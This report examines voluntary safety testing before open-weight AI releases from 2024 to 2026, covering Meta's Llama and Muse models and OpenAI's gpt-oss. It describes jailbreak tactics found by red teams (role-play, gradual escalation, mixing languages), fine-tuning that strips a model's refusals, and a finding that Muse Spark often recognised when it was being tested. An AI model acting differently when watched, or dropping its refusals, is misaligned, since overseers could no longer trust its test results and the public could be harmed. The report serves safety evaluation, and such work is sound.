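# Voluntary safety testing and delays before open-weight AI releases, 2024–2026

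## What is different about testing a model before its weights are released?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Most of the strongest models are not open-weight. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and give customers access through a website or a paid API. For most of 2024 to 2026, few binding laws specified what a developer had to test before publishing a model for download. Pre-release testing, which evaluates a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, was therefore mostly voluntary.

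A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training. A language model turns text into numbers and multiplies them by its weights through many layers to get a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training adjusts the weights until those predictions fit the training data, so the weights contain whatever the model has learned. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Anyone who has the file can run the model on a server with several expensive chips.

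### Why a release is final

A company that hosts its model can respond to safety problems after release. If users discover that the model will explain how to make a nerve agent, the company can retrain it, close accounts or put a filter in front of it. Hosted chatbots rely heavily on external guardrails, which are filters and monitors that run on the provider's servers and do not come with downloaded weights.

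Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can do little about flaws found later. It can delete the file from its own page, but not the copies other people have already downloaded. It can publish a corrected version, and most honest users will probably switch, but people who find the flaw useful will keep the old one. The developer can also publish a filter to go with the model, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it.

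Safety training is one protection that every downloader receives, because it changes the weights themselves. After the main training run, developers usually train a model further on examples of good behaviour, including polite refusals of dangerous requests. But more training can also undo this protection. A person with the weights can fine-tune the model, or train it briefly again, on examples where it complies instead of refusing. Fine-tuning can work with a few hundred or a few thousand examples, compared with the trillions of words needed for the original training run, because the model already has the knowledge and only the habit of refusing has to be removed.

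In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency that advises the president, wrote in its *Recommendations* that once a capability appears in an open-weight model, it may be impossible to remove it wholly from circulation. NTIA concluded that restrictions can therefore be most effective only before release.

The difference between hosted and open-weight models is easy to overstate, because safeguards on hosted models can be defeated too. In autumn 2024 the American and British governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. (The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in 2025, and the British one is now the AI Security Institute.) The American team tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts written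 to get round a model's refusals. These defeated the built-in safeguards in most cases, according to *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American institute's parent body. But Anthropic had those findings before it released the model, and it could keep adding defences afterwards. The developer of an open-weight model has to act on its testers' findings before release, because it can't add defences to copies that people have already downloaded.

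### What each kind of test can show

Other people will modify an open-weight model after its release, whether through extra training, added tools or just better prompts. The danger therefore depends on how well the model performs a harmful task after the most effective modification that an attacker has the resources to make. A test tries only one or a few modifications, so its result is a lower bound on the danger, leaving aside measurement error. To conclude that the model is safe to publish, a developer must also argue that attackers will not do much better than the testers did. The developer of a hosted model needs that argument less, because it controls many of the possible modifications and can watch for others.

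Capability benchmarks are the easiest tests to start with. The tester gives the model a set of questions or tasks, in biology or hacking for instance, and usually marks the answers automatically. The UK AI Security Institute's 2024 paper *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* estimates that a light round of automated tests takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. It also advises against making strong claims based on automated tests alone. In the Claude exercise, for example, the model scored well below human experts in most instances on multiple-choice questions about biological research tasks, but its scores rose, at times past the experts', when the American testers gave it bioinformatics tools. Anyone who downloads a model can add such tools at any time after release.

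Benchmarks are more useful for comparing models. Testers often give the same questions to the release candidate and to a reference model that is already available. The upgraded Claude solved 32.5% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35% for the best reference model. It solved 36% of the "apprentice" level tasks in the British institute's own set, compared with 29%. NIST warned that such small differences could fall within the margin of error. Whether "no more dangerous than what people can already get" is a good enough reason to publish a model is a separate question, about marginal risk.

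In red-teaming, people or programs try to elicit harmful behaviour from the model. The AI Security Institute had some domain experts work through the defined steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime, while others started from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and explored how far the model would help them get. This tests behaviour in more depth than a benchmark does, but it takes more labour and covers a narrower range, and the institute usually tested each scenario only once. If the red team measures how often an open-weight model refuses, the result describes how the model will behave for most users, who never modify it, but is almost worthless as evidence about an attacker who first trains the refusals away.

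Uplift studies come closest to measuring whether a model would help someone cause harm. They compare how well people do a harmful task, or a harmless proxy for one, with and without the model. Those without it typically have existing tools such as internet search. A benchmark score alone cannot show whether a novice would get further in a laboratory, but an uplift study can begin to. The studies are slow, though, and the AI Security Institute judged them impractical for every domain of concern. A proxy task also has to resemble the harmful one closely enough for the result to carry over. If participants use a version that refuses dangerous questions, the study measures the effect of the refusals as well as the model's knowledge, so a finding of little uplift may not hold for a copy modified to stop refusing.

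That problem leads to guardrail-free evaluation, in which the tester switches off the external guardrails, such as filters. This is an artificial condition for a hosted model, and the developer has to arrange it. But people who download an open-weight model get it without those guardrails, so tests of the company's hosted version with its filters on describe a different product. Switching off the filters still leaves the safety training in place. A model that refuses to answer half of a biology exam will get a low score, which is a poor measure of how much biology it knows.

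In worst-case fine-tuning, which OpenAI calls malicious fine-tuning, the developer retrains its own model to be as dangerous as it can, to estimate what an attacker could achieve. In a full version, the developer trains the model to stop refusing, trains it on material from the dangerous field, and gives it tools such as web browsing. It then runs the capability benchmarks and compares the scores with those of a reference model. This is the most direct test available of the maximum of C(m(θ)), the highest capability a modified model could reach.

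Worst-case fine-tuning is still a search, so the result depends on how hard the developer looked. A team with a week, a small budget and poor training data will underestimate what the model can be made to do. The AI Security Institute, which uses fine-tuning among other methods to draw out capabilities, admitted that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to come close to what a well-motivated actor might achieve. Techniques also improve after release. A report of worst-case fine-tuning is therefore generally more informative the more detail it gives about the data, computing power and expertise used.

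Timing also matters more for open weights. The institute suggested repeating tests over a system's life, for example when someone releases a new way of connecting models to software. The maker of a hosted model can act on a bad result from a later test, but the maker of an open one can do little beyond warning people and holding back its next model. Yet the most thorough tests, with full expert red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study, can take several weeks, just when a company is most eager to launch. The institute's staff also thought the science was too new for anyone to certify a model as safe.

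### What developers promised

The White House secured the first set of promises in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to internal and external red-teaming of new models, covering misuse in biology and cybersecurity among other risks. Eight more companies, including IBM, NVIDIA and Stability AI, joined that September. The commitments treated weights mainly as something to protect from theft, although the companies did agree that release should happen "only when intended and when security risks are considered". That wording allows open release if companies consider the security risks first, but it does not specify a test. The commitments also applied only to models more powerful overall than anything then on the market, which would exclude most open-weight models because they were less capable than the best closed ones.

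Sixteen companies made a more demanding promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. NVIDIA, MiniMax, 01.AI and Magic joined later. Each company promised to assess risks before deploying a frontier model, to define thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to publish a frontier safety framework. This framework is a policy that states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. If a company could not keep the risk below its threshold, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

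The Seoul text has no separate rule for open weights, but its logic should constrain them more than hosted models. A company can use filters and account checks to bring a hosted model under its threshold, but few safeguards still work after a model is downloaded. How much this limits a company depends on the thresholds it sets for itself. Several major open-weight developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, did not sign.

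On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new official term for AI. Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX), Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, listed its four practices:

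- internal controls that track capabilities in sensitive areas such as biology and can block a model from launching cyberattacks
- a dedicated team to run those controls
- an external auditor to verify that they work
- an independent board committee to oversee the team and review the auditor's reports.

President Trump called the pact "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as a single, deliberately light-touch page that formalises self-regulation and refers vaguely to future laws. In December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and had set January 2027 dates for control standards and board reviews.

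None of the four practices on Deutscher's list deals with publishing weights, although Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI have all published them. Tracking a model's capabilities in biology would make sense before any kind of release. Blocking cyberattacks is different, because a control that runs on the company's servers has no effect on a copy running elsewhere. An auditor could find every such control working properly and still learn very little about what a downloaded model can do.

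### What the NTIA recommended

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked the Commerce Department for advice on models with widely available weights. NTIA, part of the department, replied in July 2024 that the evidence on marginal risk did not justify restrictions at the time but did not rule them out for the future. It added that a ban would make evidence harder to gather, because outside researchers learn a good deal from open models. It proposed that the government repeatedly collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act when the marginal risks substantially outweigh the benefits. Possible actions ranged from allowing access only to hosted versions to completely banning a model's distribution. NTIA acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

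NTIA's report advised against restricting open weights, but it also wanted the government to "establish criteria to define the set of dual-use foundation models" that should undergo testing before their weights become widely available, with results public as far as possible. ("Dual-use" here means useful for serious harm as well as for good.) So, at least for some models, NTIA did not want to leave testing wholly to each developer's discretion. The report did not name the criteria, but it cautioned against relying on size alone, since Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat the older Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks.

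NTIA also treated closed models as an early warning of what open models will probably be able to do later, and called the interval the "policymaking runway". It therefore favoured independent or government audits of certain leading closed models, with compulsory audits where appropriate and where the law allowed.

### Who lets the government test

The American institute announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. MeriTalk reported that the institute has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow the government to evaluate models before the public can use them, and CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of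 models that remained unreleased. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which is the right way to test a model before an open-weight release. However, the announcement does not commit companies to submitting models whose weights they plan to publish.

Meta, whose Llama models had done the most to make open weights a mainstream product in the United States, was not among the companies with known agreements. In June 2026 the administration was pressing it to submit its models for voluntary review, according to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026), which relayed a New York Times story. *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026) described Meta as the only major US developer without a formal agreement and as still negotiating with the Commerce Department. No announcement of a signed agreement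 had surfaced by early December, though Meta may have signed one without announcing it.

In a parallel effort, an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day window for security agencies to examine the most cyber-capable models before launch, with no power to approve or block them (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The resulting framework would not apply to open-weight models, which did not yet match the top American systems, according to three people familiar with it (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026).

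One argument for that exemption is that if closed models reach each dangerous capability first, testing them gives the government early warning. But the warning only helps if somebody acts on it before open models catch up, and testing a closed model cannot show how a particular open model will behave after fine-tuning. Outsiders also could not check the terms, because on 10 September the White House had still not published the framework it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

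## What did Meta test before releasing Llama 3.1 405B, and what has it tested since?

Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024 and called it the first frontier-level open model. In Meta's comparisons, human raters found its answers about as good as those of a January 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Until then, people had mostly used models this capable through a company's servers, where the company could monitor their use.

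*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on the Llama 3 family, reports two uplift studies, one on hacking and one on chemical and biological weapons. It also covers red-teaming, automated benchmarks and a filter called Llama Guard 3. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024) describes the hacking tests in more detail. In its release-day post, *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), Meta reported that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in attackers' abilities in either area.

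### The hacking study

Of the 141 Meta employees who volunteered for the study, 62 finished it. Of these, 31 had experience breaking into computer systems, and 31 had technical backgrounds but no such experience. Wan and colleagues gave each of them two practice machines to break into, both from the "easy" tier of Hack The Box, a service that hosts hacking exercises.

Participants had one hour for each machine. In the first hour they could use a search engine. In the second they could also use Llama 3.1 405B in a chat window, though the researchers did not tell them which model it was. Half started with one machine and half with the other, so that a difference in difficulty between the machines would not distort the comparison.

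The researchers divided each break-in into four phases: scanning the network, finding a weakness, exploiting it, and taking full control of the machine. They read the participants' terminal transcripts to check which phases they had completed. With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each. Experts completed 6% fewer and saved less than two minutes on each. Neither group's change was statistically significant, and no novice completed all four phases in either hour.

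The lack of a statistically significant uplift does not show that the model gave no uplift. It would matter if novices really did complete a fifth more phases with the model's help, but their results varied so much that a study of 31 novices was too small to distinguish an improvement of that size from chance. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that their design could detect only large effects.

The result is also hard to interpret because every participant used the model in the second hour. They may have learned something in the first hour, which would make the model look more helpful than it was. Some may also have been short of time in the second hour, when sessions ran over into their meetings, which would make it look less helpful. A comparison group with only a search engine in both hours would have separated these effects from the model's.

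### The model working alone

Meta also tested whether the model could attack a computer without human help. The researchers connected it to a machine loaded with hacking tools and had it target a Windows server with known vulnerabilities, following the stages of a ransomware attack. The model found open ports and running services efficiently, but all its attempts to exploit a weakness failed.

Llama 3.1 405B did better on small artificial programs with security holes, where it scored highest of all the models tested and beat GPT-4 Turbo by 22 or 23% (the paper gives both figures). In another test, it tried to persuade simulated victims, played by a second language model, to take steps such as opening a malicious attachment. Four human graders rated its persuasiveness 2.62 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo.

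Meta did not try very hard to draw out the model's full ability in the solo hacking test. The researchers did not use advanced prompting methods, such as step-by-step reasoning, or build specialised software around the model. They said that a skilled attacker who did these things might succeed where they had failed. They also cited Google's Naptime project, which had raised scores on an earlier version of Meta's benchmark up to 20-fold just by building better software around existing models.

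Some figures also differ between the two papers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 43 solo hacking runs, 23 of them by the 405B model, while Wan and colleagues give 85. When the testers asked the 405B model to run malicious code on an attached computer, it complied 10.4% of the time according to the first paper and 1% according to the second. Perhaps the teams tested different versions of the model or counted differently. Either way, a reader cannot tell which figure describes the weights Meta released.

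### The chemical and biological study

The study of chemical and biological weapons had a better basic design because it compared teams that had the model with separate teams that did not. Teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious chemical or biological attack, covering how to acquire, produce, weaponize and deliver the agent. Some teams had no formal training, while in others both members had some training and practical experience in science or operations.

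The control teams had internet access, while the other teams also had a Llama 3 model with web search, tools for running code, and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. This was a serious attempt to show what the model could do with good tools, and it went further in that respect than the hacking tests.

Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored each plan at each of the four stages for qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail, ability to avoid detection and chance of success. They used the Delphi method, in which experts typically judge separately, see the others' judgments and then revise their own. Meta combined the results into one score per plan. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, teams with the model did not score significantly higher than teams without it. The result was the same for each model (70B and 405B) and each type of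 scenario (chemical and biological). Meta concluded that the release carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

The paper gives much less information here than Wan and colleagues gave about hacking. It mentions a preliminary study and a calculation to make sure the sample was large enough, but not the number of participants, the average scores or the margins of error, so nobody outside Meta can work out how large an uplift the study might have missed. Some of that secrecy may be justified, because detailed results could show attackers which stages a model helps with most, but the number of teams would not help them.

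The paper also does not say whether the version the teams used refused dangerous questions. If it did, the result partly reflects those refusals.

The study also tested only planning. In its post, Meta described the testing as a check on whether the model could help people "plan or carry out attacks", but nobody in the study tried to carry out even a harmless laboratory task. Novices may need the most help with the practical part of making a weapon, where experiments fail for reasons that no document mentions. A 2024 chatbot may also have been least useful there, but a planning exercise cannot establish either point.

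### Red-teaming and Llama Guard

Meta's red team included specialists in cybersecurity, attacks on machine-learning systems and content moderation, along with people who knew particular languages and regions. They looked for prompts that would get the model to break Meta's rules. Long conversations worked better than single questions. Wrapping a request in a hypothetical story, giving the model a character to play, and starting with an innocent request and gradually asking for more also worked. Mixing several languages in one conversation raised the rate of harmful answers too.

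Meta used these findings to improve its safety training and its internal benchmarks, which had more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the 405B model broke the rules much less often than a rival open model, though it also refused more harmless requests. But the red team focused on prompts, so its work provides little evidence about what someone could do by retraining the model.

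Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model that flags harmful user prompts and harmful answers from the main model, has a similar limit. When it checked both, it cut harmful English answers by 86% but roughly doubled the rate at which the system refused harmless requests. It cut harmful answers in Italian and Thai by only about half. Wan and colleagues found that it cut the 405B model's harmful answers to requests for help with cyberattacks by about 50%.

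Meta released the filter for anyone to use, but an attacker will not install it. Wan and colleagues partly allowed for this by assessing danger to third parties without filters. For companies that build products on Llama, they judged the overall risk with filters in place, because they expected those companies to use them. But they included the model's willingness to help with cyberattacks in this second group, treating it as a problem for well-meaning hosting companies and leaving out attackers who run the model at home.

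### Did Meta test a version fine-tuned for harm?

Neither paper describes one. Meta came closest by using versions with fewer restrictions. The phishing test used a "helpful-only" version, without the safety training that would make it refuse, because the researchers wanted to measure the model's ability. Participants in the hacking study had what the paper calls an "unmoderated" model.

Meta did not train the model on the dangerous subject itself. Wan and colleagues left this to later work, writing that future evaluations "could of course carry out fine-tuning". In the weapons study, the model could look up specialist knowledge in a library of scientific papers, which partly substituted for training. Meta did not measure how the results would have differed if the model had been trained on the subject.

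Meta may have left out worst-case fine-tuning because it was not yet an accepted part of releasing a model and nothing obliged Meta to go first. Cost is a less likely explanation, because a fine-tuning run needs a tiny fraction of the computing power Meta had just used to train the 405-billion-parameter model.

### What governments tested, and when

Meta's documents contain no sign that a government tested Llama 3.1 405B before its release. The safety section of the technical paper and Meta's post both describe work with outside experts, but neither mentions giving any government early access. In the post, Meta also says it supported the new government safety institutes and worked with NIST on shared definitions and methods. The American institute did not make its first testing agreements until August 2024, a month after the release. An informal or undisclosed test is still possible.

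The American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran the documented government test of Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024, when anyone could already download the model. The test was a trial for a new international network of such institutes, which first met in San Francisco on 20 November. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) appeared the same day.

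The institutes used three public benchmarks, none of which concerns weapons or hacking. GSM8K contains school math word problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions the text does not answer, to check whether the model makes up an answer. MMMLU tests knowledge in fourteen languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* acknowledges that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably already too easy to distinguish between good models.

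Easy tests suited the purpose, which was to check whether three teams measuring the same thing would get the same answer. At first, the American team scored the model at 96.4% on GSM8K, the British team at 94.8% and the Singaporean team at 89.9%, although all three had shown it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The teams compared their code and the model's answers, and traced the gap to limits on the length of the model's reasoning and to how their software picked out the final answer. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2%.

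The teams deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD2.0. The British team used basic instructions, and the model scored 73.3 on a scale that combines precision and completeness. Singapore's team added four worked examples to basic instructions, and the model scored 77.5. The American team spent longer on its prompts, gave detailed instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the model scored 82.7. Only the American team ran the multilingual test, where the model did best in English and considerably worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

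The exercise is relevant to Meta's own tests because it shows how much prompts can change a score. The model had the same weights in all three countries, but its reading score varied by more than nine points depending on how much effort testers put into their prompts. If this had been a hacking test, a developer using the British team's prompts would have reported noticeably weaker hacking ability than one using the American team's. The exercise gives no evidence about whether Llama 3.1 405B was dangerous, and the network did not claim that it did.

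### Would Meta's tests have caught a dangerous model?

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, criticised the tests, arguing that they would have missed a danger had there been one. If they are right, the test results are not evidence that the model was safe, though it may still have been safe.

A null result from a small study with variable results is only weak evidence that a model gives attackers no help. To take invented figures, suppose such a study has a 95% chance of finding nothing when the model gives no help, and a 60% chance of finding nothing when it gives modest help. A null result then favours "no help" over "modest help" by 95 to 60, or about 1.6 to 1. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should move from 50% to about 61% confidence in "no help". Meta's hacking study had few participants, allowed only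 an hour with the model, and produced results that varied a great deal, all of which raise the chance of missing modest help. Nobody outside Meta can estimate that chance for the weapons study.

Meta could have tested whether its studies were sensitive enough by giving some novices help that certainly works, such as an hour with an expert hacker, and checking whether the study detected the improvement. If that help had also produced no significant result, the study would not have been sensitive enough.

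The usual reply is that Llama 3.1 405B was not capable enough to be dangerous, so better tests would have led to the same conclusion. This is fairly convincing for hacking, the domain with the most published data. The model failed every time it tried to exploit a weakness on a real operating system. Better prompts and training would have helped, but it was far from succeeding. For chemical and biological weapons, the argument relies more on a comparison with GPT-4, which was about as good and which the public had been able to use for over a year, although only on OpenAI's terms.

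The reply is probably right about this model, but it defends the decision to release without answering the criticism of the tests. If the model was safe because it was weak, the studies contributed little to its safety, and Meta could have run them on a much stronger model and still found nothing significant. This matters for voluntary testing in general because developers need a working test before they build a model dangerous enough to fail it.

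### Thresholds based on outcomes

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Meta promised to publish a frontier safety framework. It published its *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025, covering cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (April 2026) introduced a longer, renamed second version that added the loss of human control over AI systems.

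Both versions of Meta's framework start from outcomes, whereas many companies start by listing dangerous abilities, such as a certain level of skill in biology. The 2026 version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, begins with catastrophes that Meta wants to prevent. In one, people with low or moderate skill obtain a known chemical or biological weapon of medium impact. Meta then describes a scenario that could lead to this, in which a small group learns enough science to get through complex laboratory work. Next, it lists the abilities a model would need to help, such as graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry and skill at explaining technical material to beginners. Finally, it tests for those abilities and judges how much the model would contribute to the scenario.

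That judgement puts the model in one of three classes:

| Rating before safeguards | What it means | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially contribute to any of the scenarios | Releases it |
| High | Releasing the model could substantially contribute to a scenario | Releases it only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate |
| Critical | Further development could itself substantially contribute to a scenario, or release would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned form of release | Continues development only if the risk is acceptable, and releases only if safeguards bring it down to moderate |

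Meta argues that outcomes are a more stable basis for its thresholds than abilities, because a mass poisoning would still be a catastrophe after today's benchmarks are obsolete. Focusing on outcomes also keeps the company from treating a high exam score as dangerous in itself. But since no particular score triggers a threshold, the decision depends on what counts as "substantially", and Meta does not publish the detailed steps of its scenarios, partly for security reasons. The company's Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk makes the decision, and outside experts take part where Meta thinks it appropriate.

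Parts of the framework address the complaints of 2024. Meta says it typically assesses a model before applying safeguards, which avoids mistaking a refusal for a lack of ability. It promises to test "with maximum elicitation in mind", meaning with the software and tools that would bring out the model's full ability. It also compares the risk from a model with the risk in a world without frontier AI. This is stricter than comparing it with rival models, because a developer can't excuse a dangerous model by pointing to another that is just as dangerous.

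The rule for high-risk models matters especially for open weights, because few safeguards still work once someone has downloaded the model. If Meta takes its framework seriously, it should not publish the weights of any model it rates high-risk unless it can show that the safeguards survive attempts to remove them. Worst-case fine-tuning is the obvious way to test this.

Meta also promises a preparedness report for every frontier release, open or closed, "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment". The report should set out the risk assessment, the results, the time and resources testers spent, and the access outside evaluators had. Meta promises to update the report promptly if publishing the weights of a closed model materially alters the earlier assessment.

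### From Llama 4 to Muse Spark Open

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4, its first major open model after the framework appeared. Meta published a model card for it but no research paper on the scale of the one for Llama 3. In the card, Meta wrote that it had assessed chemical, biological and cyber risks, and that the models did not plausibly enable catastrophic cyberattacks. It did not describe any studies in enough detail to compare them with those of 2024.

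Meta's next family of models, Muse Spark, began as a closed product in April 2026, and this time the company published much more. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* included findings from Apollo Research, an outside company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any model it had previously examined. This makes good test results harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* then covered the updated closed model in the framework's areas of catastrophic risk.

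On 10 August 2026 Meta released the first open model of the family, Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg published a manifesto for open-source AI at the same time. Meta's model card, which the user arpecious reposted in *Optime 30B*, describes Glimmer as "distilled from Muse Spark", meaning that Meta trained it to imitate that much larger model.

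The reports on Muse Spark offer some indirect reassurance about Glimmer, since a small distilled model usually has less knowledge than the original. They cannot show how reliably Glimmer refuses harmful requests, because distillation may not transfer abilities and safety behavior equally. It is unclear whether Meta ran dangerous-capability tests on Glimmer itself. Meta may not count a 30-billion-parameter model as frontier AI, in which case its promise of a preparedness report would not apply.

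Muse Spark Open, released on 15 October 2026, is a more important case. It has 816 billion parameters, twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B, but uses only 42 billion of them at each step. Meta pointed out in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the model runs on two Apple desktop computers. Anyone who buys those computers can run it without a hosting company, so nobody would be watching for misuse.

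Meta prepared this version with extra safety training, which made the model "more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system guardrails", according to its model card, quoted in Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026). Robustness without guardrails is the right aim, and in 2024 Meta had relied more on filters that users could choose to install. Lambert, who follows open models closely, thought the release was probably Muse Spark 1.2 with this training added, which lowered its score on a general index of ability by about one point. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms the version.

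The same PyTorch announcement covered software for training the model further, by showing it examples or by rewarding it for good results. Meta's own post recommended this software to developers. Most people will use it to make the model better at their work, but it can also be used to remove the extra safety training, and it was ready on the first day. The licence's acceptable use policy gives Meta grounds to act against a company that breaks it, but won't deter someone who is already planning a crime.

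Meta wrote that it had evaluated Muse Spark Open under its framework, and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". This could mean that the model rated moderate before any safeguards, and so would be acceptable even if someone removed them all. It could also mean that the model rated high and extra safety training brought it down to moderate, a rating that would hold only if the training survived fine-tuning. Meta did not say which in its announcement, and it mentioned neither worst-case fine-tuning nor any outside tester.

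Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open before its full evaluation report. The post promised that report "soon" and referred readers to the model card for detailed results. In July 2024, by contrast, Meta described its uplift studies on the day it published the Llama 3.1 405B weights, so critics could point out the flaws immediately.

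## How did OpenAI test gpt-oss, and what did the 2025 delay achieve?

OpenAI tried to train gpt-oss to be harmful in 2025, before releasing it, and published the method and most of the results. Meta's papers on Llama 3.1 describe no such attempt.

gpt-oss is a pair of open-weight models, the first language models whose weights OpenAI had published since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single data-centre chip. The smaller one has 21 billion and runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI did its worst-case testing on the larger model because it is the more capable of the two.

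### Two delays

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 31 March 2025 that the company would release an open-weight reasoning model in the coming months. He promised the same safety tests that OpenAI's other models go through, plus extra work because outsiders would modify this one. On 10 June he postponed the release until later in the summer, explaining only that the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing".

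On 11 July, Altman again postponed the launch, which had been planned for the following week. This time he gave safety as the reason, writing that OpenAI needed time to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas". OpenAI released gpt-oss 25 days later, on 5 August.

OpenAI has not published a schedule of what it did in those 25 days, but some of it can be inferred from the release dates of rival models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 on 11 July, and Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking on 25 July. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares gpt-oss with both models and explains that they came out partway through the process, so OpenAI must have run those comparisons during the delay.

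SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies risks from biotechnology, tested a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had retrained to be dangerous. It finished its tests before Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, so OpenAI had begun this worst-case fine-tuning, and had an outside group test the result, by about the time Altman announced the second delay.

The outside review of OpenAI's methods is harder to date. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, recalled that OpenAI wanted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. The delay lasted 16 business days, so the review would have fit within it, but it could also have taken place in June.

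### The attacker OpenAI imagined

The main account of the testing is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025). They criticised earlier open-weight developers, including Meta, for estimating harm from how often the released version of a model refuses unsafe requests. Their criticism of refusal rates is sound, but it is a little unfair to Meta, which also ran uplift studies.

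OpenAI assumed an attacker who is skilled in machine learning, can collect specialist data, and has a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. This attacker cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but can do a lot of extra training on it.

The imagined attacker could spend as much on modifying gpt-oss-120b as OpenAI spent on the computing to train it. Training took 2.1 million chip-hours, which comes to about $4 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Very few criminals could afford that. However, Wallace and colleagues do not report what they spent on their own retraining, so readers cannot tell whether they used as much computing power as they assumed an attacker would have.

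The definition also leaves out anyone better funded. METR gave the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. An attacker who started from that version would benefit from the start-up's spending.

### Retraining the model for harm

The researchers relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. They used OpenAI's in-house system for training its reasoning models, so they had better tools than almost any attacker would.

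OpenAI first removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly zero, but it did not become noticeably less capable, as measured by its score on GPQA, a difficult science exam.

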